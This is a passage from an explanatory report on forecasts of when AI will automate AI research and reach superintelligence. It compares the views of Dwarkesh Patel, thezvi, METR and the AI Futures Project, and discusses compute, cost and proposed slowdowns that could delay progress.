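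The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also moved his forecasts much earlier. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and considers 2027 plausible.

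Patel's main argument is that AI research resembles the mathematics in which AI has recently made rapid progress, because in both a researcher can find many overlooked results by persistently trying known ideas. This argument applies only partly to software projects. An agent can try a thousand ways to make a program faster and measure each one, but it can't quickly test ideas about what customers will want next year.

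Others found the update too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. thezvi also asks why anyone should change their forecast so much because of a report that mostly confirmed what the AI companies had been saying.

Some people who take the horizon data seriously forecast later dates. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* gave a median forecast of three years to artificial general intelligence, even though it also forecast slower horizon growth. In Thomas Kwa's simpler model at METR, AI does 99% of AI R&D only in the early 2030s.

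### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasts differ partly because they refer to different milestones. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, AI will reach a month-long horizon on METR's tasks two years before it reaches a year-long horizon on real work. Someone who forecasts 2027 for the first and someone who forecasts 2029 for the second may therefore have the same view of AI progress. thezvi adds that people confuse the date when a capable system exists with the date when it has some effect on the world, or when people are no longer involved in AI research.

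The doubling time accounts for more of the spread in forecast dates at long horizons. For a year-long horizon on real work, the table's dates run from July 2029 to February 2032 depending only on which constant doubling time the forecaster uses.

The forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 depend mostly on feedback. If the best 50% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would be about 520 hours, or three working months, at the end of 2027, and a tenth of that on real work. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would be about five working months. It would be 14 working months if the doubling time fell at once to 69 days, as METR's 1.9-fold acceleration would imply for TH1.1's trend. A forecaster who expects full automation of research in 2027 therefore has to believe that horizons will soon grow much faster, or that an AI system with a horizon of only a few months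 can run a research programme.

The AI Futures Project's revisions show how much this assumption matters. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model did, in significant part because it expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. According to thezvi, Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. METR's doubling time hardly changed between those two forecasts, so it can't explain the three-year shift.

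Naam disputes both the starting point and the feedback. If 80% horizons on real work are still only minutes long and growing slowly, automating whole projects is many more doublings away, and AI can't yet do enough of the research to speed it up greatly. New success rates from inside the companies would help settle this disagreement sooner than new benchmark scores, because both sides already agree that benchmark scores are rising fast.

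### What could slow progress down

METR's tentative finding that nothing would hold Anthropic back covers only the next 12 months, and most dates in the table are later than that.

Companies may not be able to keep increasing compute and staff at the recent rate. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how much this could delay AI progress. At 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in training compute and human labour, the step moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, before counting any extra help from AI.

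Growth in reinforcement learning could also reach a limit. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that this would slow horizon growth to about threefold a year. If the slowdown came at the end of 2027, AI would reach a year-long horizon on METR's tasks around March 2029 instead of July 2028.

Progress may also become too expensive to sustain at its present rate. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam reports that their analysis attributes much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Spending can't keep growing faster than revenue forever, so an acceleration that depends on it would eventually fade.

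Using the agents is expensive too. OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of usage each used $23,000 worth of agents a day in October, more than double the September figure. That is nearly $6 million each over 250 working days. An AI company may gain enough from faster research to justify the expense, but a company that maintains payroll software probably would not. People could therefore keep doing many ordinary software projects for some time after AI is able to do them, at least until prices fall.

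Finally, companies or governments could deliberately slow development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe. A one-year halt to all frontier development would delay every date in the table by about a year. If companies instead halved the rate of horizon growth, a month-long horizon on METR's tasks would arrive about seven months later, and a year-long horizon on real work nearly three years later, because AI has further to go to reach the second.
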